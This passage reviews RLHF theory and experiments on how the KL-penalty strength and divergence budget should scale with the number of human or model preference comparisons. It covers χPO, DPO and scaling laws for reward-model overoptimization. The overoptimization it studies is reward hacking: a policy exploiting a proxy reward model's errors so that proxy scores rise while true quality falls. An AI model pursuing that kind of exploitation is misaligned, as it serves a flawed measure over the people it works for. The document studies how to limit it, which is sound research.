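The reference model has C = 1, the best possible value. In the three-response example, C is 1.15 for the policy at β = 2 and 4.6 for the policy at β = 0.5. A policy that always gives the best response, which the reference model gives one time in ten, has C = 10.

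The coefficient C limits how much larger the reward model's error can be on the policy's responses than on the reference model's. If its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is s², its average error on the policy's responses is at most about s√C. Since s² falls like 1/M, where M is the number of labels, the error bound for a policy with C = 10 is roughly the same as the bound for the reference model with a tenth as many labels.

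C is at least exp(K), where K is the divergence, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. A policy 10 nats from its reference model therefore has a coefficient of at least 22,000. If rewards follow a normal distribution, C is exp(2K), or about 485 million for the same policy. This is why a safe divergence budget is thought to grow only with the logarithm of M.

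Those figures are too pessimistic for a reward model that generalizes well. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a different measure, D², which is how large the squared error on any single response could be, relative to the average squared error on the reference model's responses. For a reward model that is linear in d features, well-chosen data can bring D² down to about d, however many responses exist. A neural reward model has no such simple formula, so its coverage might be anywhere between these extremes.

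### A penalty that grows as fast as the error

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the penalty itself. They start from a supervised fine-tuned reference model and replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. Penalizing it amounts to penalizing C. The two penalties differ in what they average over the policy's responses:

KL penalty = β × average of log(q/p)

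chi-squared penalty = β × average of q/p

If a response is 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, it counts as 10 in the KL average and 22,000 in the chi-squared average.

This helps because it limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, however far the policy moves. Its reward may be overestimated by up to s√C, and the penalty subtracts βC. The difference, s√C − βC, is largest when √C = s/(2β), where it equals s²/(4β). A KL penalty does not limit the gain in this way, because s√C can grow exponentially in K while the penalty grows only in proportion to K.

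The main theorem of Huang and colleagues bounds how far the trained policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Leaving out constant factors, and letting s² absorb the other quantities that multiply 1/M, the bound is

shortfall ≤ s√C + βC + s²/β

The term s√C is the error in judging the comparison policy, which does not depend on β. The term βC is the penalty the comparison policy would incur, so a strong pull may keep training from reaching that policy. The term s²/β is the damage from exploited errors, which grows as the pull weakens.

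Lowering β shrinks βC and raises s²/β. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

β = s/√C

β falls like 1/√M because s does. With s = 0.1 and C = 4, the best β is 0.05 and each of the three terms is 0.2. Quadrupling the data halves s, β and all three terms. Going from 5,000 comparisons to a million divides β by about 14, whereas the 1/M rule would divide it by 200.

This is the clearest theoretical case for weakening the pull as feedback accumulates, but it gives only the rate at which to weaken it. The best β depends on the coverage and true reward of policies that nobody has measured, and Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose β from data. A developer who knows nothing about C can set β = s and still get an error that falls like 1/√M, though the error grows faster with C than it would under the best β.

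Even that requires a value for s, and the theorem's value is far too large to use. It depends on the logarithm of the number of policies the model could represent, which is about 11 billion for a model with a billion 16-bit weights. With a million comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, s exceeds 1,500. A β of that size would leave the policy practically at the reference model. Trained networks presumably behave as if they could represent far fewer policies, but the theorem doesn't provide that smaller number.

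### Why the same schedule is dangerous with a KL penalty

The practical algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of q/p, χPO uses q/p plus its logarithm, which corresponds to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. The chi-squared term protects against thin data, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero, as the DPO derivation requires. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL weight can be any positive fraction of the chi-squared weight without changing the guarantee.

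The two penalties allow very different amounts of movement at the same β. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes no response more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). With R = 1, the limits are as follows.

| β | Mixed chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,000 |
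| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |

Halving β roughly doubles the mixed limit but squares the KL limit. If β falls like 1/√M, the mixed limit grows like √M, more slowly than the amount of data, while the KL limit grows like exp(√M) and soon exceeds the amount of data.

Huang and colleagues turn this into an example in which no β works well for DPO. A prompt has a safe response worth 0.5, which the reference model gives half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2M). One of them is worth 1 and the other nothing, and the developer doesn't know which. A worthless filler response takes up the remaining probability. In about one data set in seven, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so the data fit both possibilities equally well. Suppose the developer then guesses wrong. With M = 10,000, the KL-penalized policy behaves like this:

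| β | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Loss compared with always giving the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.054 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0.34 |

The turning point is β = 1/(2 log M), or 0.054 here. At any lower β, the loss stays above about a quarter, no matter how large M is.

Keeping β above the turning point solves that problem but causes errors on a second prompt that Huang and colleagues add, where the safe response beats the alternatives by only a small amount. If that amount is 1/log M, any β above the turning point leaves at least 12% of the probability on the inferior responses. The developer has to use one β for both prompts, so the error can't fall faster than about 1/log M. To halve an error of that size, a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million. With χPO and β proportional to 1/√M, four times the data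 is enough.

The example is a worst case in which the rare responses become rarer as M grows. With any fixed pair of responses, enough data would include both. But a language model can write so many different texts that some will always be too rare to appear in the data, and a weakly penalized policy will favour whichever of them the reward model overrates. Even in this example, the error still goes to zero if β stays well above the turning point, for example at 1/log M, but only very slowly.

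A small experiment supports this. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. At β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% of the time and DPO 14.7%, and DPO's win rate fell to 0.5% after four passes. χPO held up better partly because it pulls harder toward the reference model at the same β, and its policies did stay closer to that model. Neither method's best result came at the lower β. The data set was the same size throughout, so the experiment does not test whether the best β falls like 1/√M.

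### A faster rate for a different target

Zhao and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. When they keep the KL penalty and hold β fixed, the error falls like 1/M instead of 1/√M. This suggests that a KL penalty makes learning faster, which might look like a reason to leave β alone.

The gain comes from the shape of the penalized objective. A policy's shortfall on that objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, T. If the reward model's errors are small and have variance v, they move the policy about v/(2β²) nats away from T, so the shortfall is about v/(2β). With β = 0.5 and errors of typical size 0.1, it is 0.01. Since v falls like 1/M, where M is the amount of data, the shortfall is roughly c/(βM), where c depends on the reward model's complexity and the range of rewards. Four times as much data therefore halves the errors and quarters the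 shortfall.

However, this measures the distance to the penalized optimum, which changes with β. In the three-response example at β = 2, more data brings the average reward closer to 0.76 but never past it.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) bounds the gap between a trained policy and the optimum. The bound falls like 1/M when the gap is measured on the penalized objective, but only like 1/√M when the same two policies are compared on true reward. The rates differ because, at the optimum, a small step further from the reference model still raises reward at a rate of β per nat. The penalty cancels that change in the penalized objective but not in the reward itself.

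A fixed β makes sense if each nat of divergence does real harm of that size. The penalized objective is then what the developer actually wants, and the fast rate describes how quickly more labels help. A developer who cares only about true reward has to count the bias as well. Take a comparison policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is L. On the penalized objective, the optimum does at least as well as this policy, which pays a penalty of βL. The trained policy falls short of the optimum by c/(βM), and its true reward is at least its penalized score. So

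shortfall in true reward ≤ βL + c/(βM)

This is smallest at

β = √( c/(LM) )

where it equals 2√(cL/M). Once β is free to move, the 1/M rate disappears and the best β falls like 1/√M, the same rate as for χPO.

However, Zhao and colleagues prove the fast rate only after a "burn-in" of about D²c/β² labels. Substituting the β above gives a burn-in of D²L × M, which exceeds the developer's M labels whenever D²L is greater than 1. It usually is, because D² is never below 1 and L is usually at least a few nats for a policy worth training for. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the burn-in grows in proportion to M.

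The smallest β that the burn-in permits is D√(c/M), which is D√L times as large as the value that minimizes the formula. With D² = 100 and L = 10, β has to be 32 times as large, and the guaranteed shortfall is 16 times as large. So under good coverage, the theory supports lowering β in proportion to 1/√M, but from a much higher starting point than the simple formula gives.

### What later work has settled

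Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the exact limits of the fast rate in a simpler setting. They assume S prompts, A possible responses to each, and numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Their algorithm subtracts a margin from each response's average rating and then applies the usual KL-tilted formula. With C now standing for the largest ratio q/p under the penalized optimum, the error behaves like SAC/(βM) as long as β is above about

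√( SAC/M )

Below that value it stays near √(SAC/M), however small β gets. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses each and C = 10, the crossover is at about β = 0.3 for a million ratings and 0.1 for ten million.

So in this setting a very small β does not cause runaway exploitation of errors. The KL penalty is statistically unnecessary because the margins already protect against sparse data. This is the worst-case counterpart of the Bayesian result that a correct posterior needs no penalty. However, C can rise as β falls, so a weaker pull can still have a drawback.

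*Sharp Analysis* requires the reference model to cover the whole range of responses. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) requires it to cover only the penalized optimum, and proves that this condition is sufficient and necessary for the fast rate. It uses pessimism to achieve that rate.

Standard RLHF has no margins, so *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) is the closest match to practice. It proves that using the estimated reward without correction also gives the fast rate at a fixed β. The proof relies on the KL penalty to keep every candidate optimum within a bounded ratio of the reference model. That bound is exponential in 1/β, and Ji and colleagues list the resulting error as proportional to exp(1/β)/(βM) for rewards between 0 and 1. The exponential factor is 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million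 at β = 0.05. For the guarantee to improve with M, β can fall no faster than about 1/log M, the same limit as in the DPO example.

Suppose a developer uses β = 0.1 at 5,000 comparisons and follows each rule up to a million.

| Rule | Setting it comes from | β at a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/M | A prior set against one factor per comparison | 0.0005 |
| 1/√M | Mixed chi-squared penalty, or KL with good coverage | 0.007 |
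| 1/log M | KL penalty with an uncorrected reward model and poor coverage | 0.062 |

The last row is closest to how most developers train, and it supports cutting the penalty by less than 40% for 200 times as much data. That figure comes from worst-case arguments, so a particular model might tolerate a bigger cut. But to know that, a developer would need evidence about coverage, which M alone doesn't provide.

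Research in 2026 has mostly extended the fast rate to new settings. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves it for a penalty that measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) covers tasks with several steps and unpredictable outcomes. It reduces the amount of data needed for the guarantee from the seventh power of the number of steps to the fourth. These papers take β as given and study how quickly a policy approaches the optimum for that β, so they do not address how β should change with M.

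### When the assumptions fail

All these rates assume that the reward model could match people's true preferences exactly if it had enough data. If even the closest available reward model is wrong, s² eventually stops falling, and so does the best β in the χPO bound, which is s/√C.

Bad labels have the same effect. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, study a data set in which each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary source instead of a real preference. Their bound on the squared error is roughly c/M + α, where c again stands for the complexity of the model. Putting this into the χPO formula gives

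β = √( (c/M + α) / C )

With c = 1,000 and 1% bad labels, the two parts are equal at M = 100,000. Beyond that point, more data could lower β by at most 29%, whereas the 1/√M rule would lower it by 90% by M = 10,000,000. The floor may be lower than this, since Zhou and colleagues believe that α² could replace α in the squared error. The two parts would then be equal at ten million comparisons, but β would still level off.

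The Bradley-Terry model also matters, because it assigns each response a single score. Real preferences can go in circles, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. There may then be no best response, so theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two situations in which such a policy exists and the data cover it well, because it makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference model does. Yet any training method, given any number of comparisons, has an error of at least 1/8 in one of the two. To know that a policy is unbeaten, a developer needs to know how it does against every rival, including rivals that the data don't cover. Huang and colleagues offer a method for preferences that single scores can't represent, but it needs broader coverage.

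### Which labels count

These formulas use M as a proxy for accuracy on the responses that the policy will write. The proxy works only if new labels come from the same source as the old ones. In the earlier example with two rare responses, M was 10,000, β was 0.1 and the loss was 0.01. If the developer buys 990,000 more comparisons, all between the safe response and the filler, M rises to a million and the 1/√M rule cuts β to 0.01. None of the new labels involves the rare responses, so the reward model is still wrong about those responses. At β = 0.01 the policy gives the worthless rare response almost every time, and the loss rises to 0.5.

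When developers pool comparisons from many sources, the responses may come from other models or from an older version of the same one. Most of the papers above assume that the reference model wrote the responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) drops that assumption and measures how well whichever policy produced the data covers the penalized optimum, which depends on β. Weakening the pull therefore changes which responses the labels need to cover, and the existing labels may cover the new ones less well.

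Labels on the policy's own responses are much more useful. In the example, the policy at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 1.5% of the time. If annotators compare 1,000 pairs of responses from that policy, the rare response will appear about 29 times, compared with 0.1 times on average in 1,000 pairs from the reference model. Twenty-nine comparisons are usually enough to reveal the developer's mistake, since people would prefer the safe response 62% of the time and the developer's wrong guess predicts 38%. Once the mistake is fixed, lowering β to 0.05 gives an average true reward of 0.84, compared with 0.16 if it isn't.

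Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for a two-stage procedure:

1. Annotators label responses from the reference model, and the developer fits a reward model and trains an intermediate policy.
2. Annotators label responses from the intermediate policy, and the developer refits the reward model on both sets and trains the final policy.

The first stage needs enough labels to bring the reward error below about β on every response. The final policy then can't make any response more than about 55 times as likely as the intermediate policy does, so the second batch of labels covers it well. To get within ε of the penalized optimum, the procedure needs a number of labels proportional to

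D²/β² + 1/(βε)

Their comparable result under a different coverage condition is proportional to C/(βε), where C is the largest ratio q/p among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Poor coverage adds a fixed amount to the feedback required in the first formula but multiplies the total in the second. If D² and C were both 1,000, with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formulas would give 110,000 and ten million. D² and C measure different things, so the exact ratio between these results means little, but the first formula's advantage grows as the developer asks for more precision.

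The procedure needs only one extra round of labelling, which suits developers who find it expensive to collect labels during training. But halving β quadruples the number of labels needed in the first stage, because the first batch has to be accurate enough to produce a useful intermediate policy.

Labels on a policy's own responses are also better at correcting overrated responses than underrated ones. Training makes the policy produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates, so these soon appear in the samples and annotators can rate them lower. A good response that the reward model underrates may never appear. If the pull is too strong, the policy's samples will hardly differ from the reference model's. At β = 1, the same 1,000 comparisons would include the overrated rare response only 0.2 times on average, so the developer would probably not discover the mistake.

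## How far from the reference model can a given number of comparisons take a policy?

The best values of β in the previous section depend on coverage and on the rewards of policies that nobody has tested. An experimenter can avoid this problem by letting a policy drift from its reference model, measuring its true quality along the way, and noting where it stops improving. The divergence at that point, in nats, is the budget K. Repeating the experiment with reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons, M, shows how K grows with M.

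### Gains that rise and then fall

Measuring true quality at many points takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimized policies against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The reference model was a supervised fine-tuned GPT-3, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

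They optimized with best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The resulting policy has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N from the reference model, or 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. They also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a KL penalty in only one set of runs.

Either way, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had peaked and begun to fall. Writing d for √K, they fitted these curves to the gold reward's gain over the reference model:

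best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b · log d)

The constant a mostly determines the early gain, and b determines how quickly further divergence erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted their later results up to 10 nats. They note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the reference model, where its slope is infinite.

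Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the location of the peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| K at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| K at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak K | 7.4 times the peak K |

Both curves are fairly flat near their peaks. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is twice the optimum still keeps 83% of the peak gain on the best-of-N curve and 92% on the other.

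However, the location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to a and b. If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. If a better reward model cuts b by a tenth, the peak moves to 106 nats. The same improvement moves the best-of-N peak only 23% further out.

### What more comparisons changed

If we knew how a and b depend on M, we could calculate the right budget from these formulas. To measure that dependence, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons while holding the proxy at 12 million parameters. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size.

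Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which is the same amount of training as those four passes, lowered it to 0.655. So the improvement came from new comparisons, and extra training on the old ones did not raise the gold score.

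Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Larger proxies improved faster, but they needed nearly as much data to cross the threshold. The values of a and b followed a clean pattern as proxy size changed but not as the data grew, so Gao and colleagues had no formula for the best K at a given M. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, a developer could set the budget by validation loss and ignore M.

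Policy size mattered less than expected. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same K, so the budget seems to depend mainly on the reward model.

Surprisingly, β did not affect the gold score at a given K in Gao and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty. A higher β made the policy settle at a smaller K, much as stopping the training early would have. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same K, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

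If the finding holds more widely, β matters only through the K it produces. A developer with more feedback could then raise the budget by training for longer, without changing β.

Divergences in nats are not directly comparable across methods, though. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and those changes also add to K. A safe budget measured with best-of-N could therefore be much too small for reinforcement learning.

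### The same pattern in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons and seven values of β. They also tested IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO that use different loss functions. The reference models were supervised fine-tuned versions of the same models, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people.

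Win rates rose and then fell as K increased. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in K, although a quadratic in √K fitted about as well. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no over-optimization when trained with IPO.

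Many of the runs with a weak pull did best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. Each new batch of comparisons also brought more training steps, and K rose throughout, so the extra steps, rather than the extra comparisons, may have taken the policies past their peak. Training repeatedly on the first 23,000 comparisons could have had the same effect.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example involving three responses. Suppose annotators compare the first two twice, prefer each once, and never compare the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two minimizes the DPO loss. So does one that always gives the third, because the loss depends only on the relative odds of responses that annotators compared. Each new comparison adds a constraint, but there are far more possible responses than comparisons.

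*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested values of β from 0.01 to 100 on a similar task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. Performance again rose and then fell as K grew, and six loss functions reached similar peaks at similar values of K. The best β was about 1 for squared losses and about 10 for most others. In a second experiment, where a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the summaries, the best β was between 0.1 and 1 for every loss. Because the loss and the evaluation set-up can each change the best β tenfold, K is easier to compare across studies.

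### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Four years after Gao and colleagues left the role of M open, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for it. They start with a simplified model in which a large pool of possible responses have true rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference model picks among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the labels from all M comparisons.

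Aouad and colleagues prove that the policy's gain over the reference model satisfies

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The ceiling is the smaller of the two terms, which the proof handles separately. The divergence term gives σ√(2K), the limit derived in the first section for normally distributed rewards.

The limit set by the data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about uncompared responses, and choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than someone who knows the exact reward of every compared response and picks the best suitable one. The largest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Here m is about 2pM, plus 1 for the option of picking an uncompared response.

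Annotators can come fairly close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response that its budget allows. For large K and M, its gain approaches the same formula with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The new term is about half as large, so the gain is lower by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their win rate gives the same result in the limit.

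Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and they warn that a larger one risks over-optimization. With p = 1/2, the numbers are as follows.

| Comparisons, M | Upper limit on useful K (nats) | K that the ranking method can use (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 4.3σ |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 4.8σ |
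| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 5.3σ |

A hundred times as much data raises the upper limit on K by half, from 9.2 to 13.8 nats. For a normal reward distribution, K = σ²/(2β²), so β = σ/√(2K), and this increase lowers β only from 0.233σ to 0.190σ, a factor of 1.22. In the earlier example of a developer who goes from 5,000 comparisons to a million, the rule lowers β from 0.1 to 0.079.

The budget depends on p and M only through their product, pM, so relevance matters as much as quantity. A million comparisons in which one response in 200 suits the prompt support the same budget as 10,000 comparisons in which half the responses do.

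### Why β ∝ 1/√M can give the same budget

In learning theory, the best β for χPO, which penalizes the chi-squared and KL divergences together, falls like 1/√M. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces β by a factor of ten, which appears to be a much larger cut than the earlier result supports. Most of the disagreement disappears when both results are converted into nats, although neither paper makes the comparison.

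If rewards range from 0 to R, the mixed penalty stops any response from becoming more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. K is the average logarithm of that ratio over the policy's responses, so it can't exceed log(1 + R/β). Suppose the developer sets β = R/√M. Then

K ≤ log(1 + √M) ≈ ½ log M

which is 4.6 nats at 10,000 comparisons and 6.9 at a million. The ranking method of Aouad and colleagues can use log(p√(2M)), which is also ½ log M apart from a constant.

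Under a pure KL penalty, the limit on the ratio is exp(R/β). The same schedule then limits K only to √M nats, which is 100 nats at 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 at a million. To keep K below ½ log M with this penalty, the developer would need β = 2R/log M. This is the 1/log M rule from the previous section, and it cuts β by a factor of 1.5 between 10,000 and a million comparisons.

| Setting | Cut in β from 10,000 to a million comparisons | Limit on K (nats) |
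|---|---|---|
| Mixed penalty, bounded rewards | 10 times | 4.6 → 6.9 |
| KL penalty, bounded rewards, worst case | 1.5 times | 4.6 → 6.9 |
| KL penalty, normal rewards | 1.22 times | 9.2 → 13.8 |

These results disagree about β mainly because the same β allows very different amounts of movement under different penalties. They broadly agree that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, as the coverage coefficient in the previous section also suggested.

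### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested their prediction in an updated version of the earlier OpenAI experiment. The gold model was Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from the reference model and split them into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on all the pairs from 2 to 1,000 of these prompts, which gave 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any N. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which applies the reward-tilted formula to the sampled responses, and with noisy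 labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones.

If the peak gain follows the ceiling, it should grow like √(log M). They fitted that form and three alternatives, each with a free intercept and slope. R² is the share of the variation in peak gain that a fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
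| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they can't always distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and slightly worse with exact ones, and statistical tests found no significant difference in any of the four settings. The tests did favour √(log M) for both larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, if they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

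If the peak gain is proportional to log M and also to √K, the best K would grow like (log M)². Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would then multiply the best K by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and β would be divided by 1.5 instead of 1.22.

A bigger limitation is that Aouad and colleagues fitted the peak *gain* but not the K at which it occurred. Their best-of-N policies also stopped at 8.0 nats. With p = 1/2, the recommended budget, log(pM), passes that level at about 6,000 comparisons and reaches 11.9 nats at 300,000. Tilting can't go beyond 9.0 nats on a pool of 8,192 responses. So for most of the data sizes, the experiment could not have found a peak at the recommended budget.

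The theory also doesn't explain why the experiment worked. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so if rewards were independent, nobody could tell which winners were better than others. A policy choosing among the labelled responses could then gain at most 0.56σ, however large M was, and it would gain nothing on new prompts with new responses. The proxies succeeded because a neural network applies what it learns from one response to others, which the theory represents only loosely through p. The data sets also grew from two prompts to 1,000, so some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels.

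Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and actual policy training as future work. A model supplied all their labels, and they simulated optimization by choosing among or reweighting sampled responses.

Trained policies often go well past log(pM). *Beyond RLHF* (2025) compares several training methods on the Reddit summaries. Its 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary RLHF was 24 nats from its supervised fine-tuned reference model, and GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 82% of the time. If the training data contained about 92,000 comparisons, as it did for Rafailov and colleagues, log(pM) was 10.7 nats. The policy might have done better at 10.7 nats, but it had not collapsed at more than twice that. The high figure fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses more nats for the same gain, so the formula may be more useful for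 predicting how a budget grows than for setting its size.

### A plateau or a decline

The theorem's ceiling stops rising once K passes log(pM), but it never falls, so the theorem doesn't show that exceeding log(pM) does any harm. In the ranking construction, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy, so a larger budget can't hurt the policy. A correct posterior needs no penalty for the same reason.

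The declines that other researchers observed must therefore come from proxies that are worse than a posterior mean. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, can produce such a proxy when data is limited. Suppose each response has its own score, and one response appears in a single comparison and wins it. Raising its score always makes the recorded choice more probable, so the best-fitting score is infinite. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, examines this kind of overfitting. With a finite data set, loosening the KL limit on a maximum-likelihood reward can produce a poor policy.

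Human judges see the decline too. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they rated policies at two points during ordinary PPO training. The policy had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although its proxy reward rose throughout.

Two thresholds for K may therefore depend on M, one beyond which extra divergence gains nothing and another beyond which it does harm. Aouad and colleagues give a formula for the first. The second depends on how the proxy fails away from its training data. Gao and colleagues capture this failure with b, which they could not express as a clean function of M.

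### Collecting labels in rounds

The logarithmic law assumes that annotators choose all the pairs in advance. Gao and colleagues consider what might happen if a developer instead retrained the reward model on fresh labels as the policy moved. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that √K adds up across rounds. After k equal rounds, the reinforcement learning curve becomes

gain = d × (a − b · log d + b · log k)

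The peak then moves to k times the original d, which is k² times the original K. Three rounds would multiply the best budget by nine and the peak gain by three. Tripling a single batch of comparisons adds only about 1.1 nats to the budget under the logarithmic law.

Gao and colleagues did not test this and say that it must break down when k is large. Assuming that a and b stay constant is also optimistic, because later policies may be harder to improve. But the calculation supports the earlier point that labels on a policy's own responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the reference model's. A developer who has collected feedback this way may be able to let the policy move much further from the reference model than M alone would suggest.

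### What human labels add

No published study seems to have reported the best β for different numbers of human comparisons, though several come close.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used a supervised fine-tuned version of GPT-3 as their reference model. They varied the strength of the penalty in one experiment and the amount of reward-model data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, in another. They report the results separately, so the results don't show whether the best penalty changed with the amount of data.

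*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, summarizes two other findings from Anthropic's early RLHF work. Reward rose roughly in proportion to √K during training, and the reward model's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Both findings are consistent with a budget that grows slowly, but neither gives its size.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to predict how much a given proxy will help. For small K, they derive

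gain ≈ A√K + BK

which has the same form as the best-of-N curve from 2022. The coefficient A equals √2 times the standard deviation of human-rated quality times its correlation with the proxy. With a perfect proxy, the first term is the familiar σ√(2K). If more comparisons raise a proxy's correlation with human ratings from 0.5 to 0.6, the first term grows by a fifth at every K, with no change in the budget.

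Predictions from this formula were more accurate than those based on A alone. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to 0.10 nats, a tiny fraction of the budgets developers use. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with another reward model, the gain was about half what an ideal tilted policy would have achieved at the same K.

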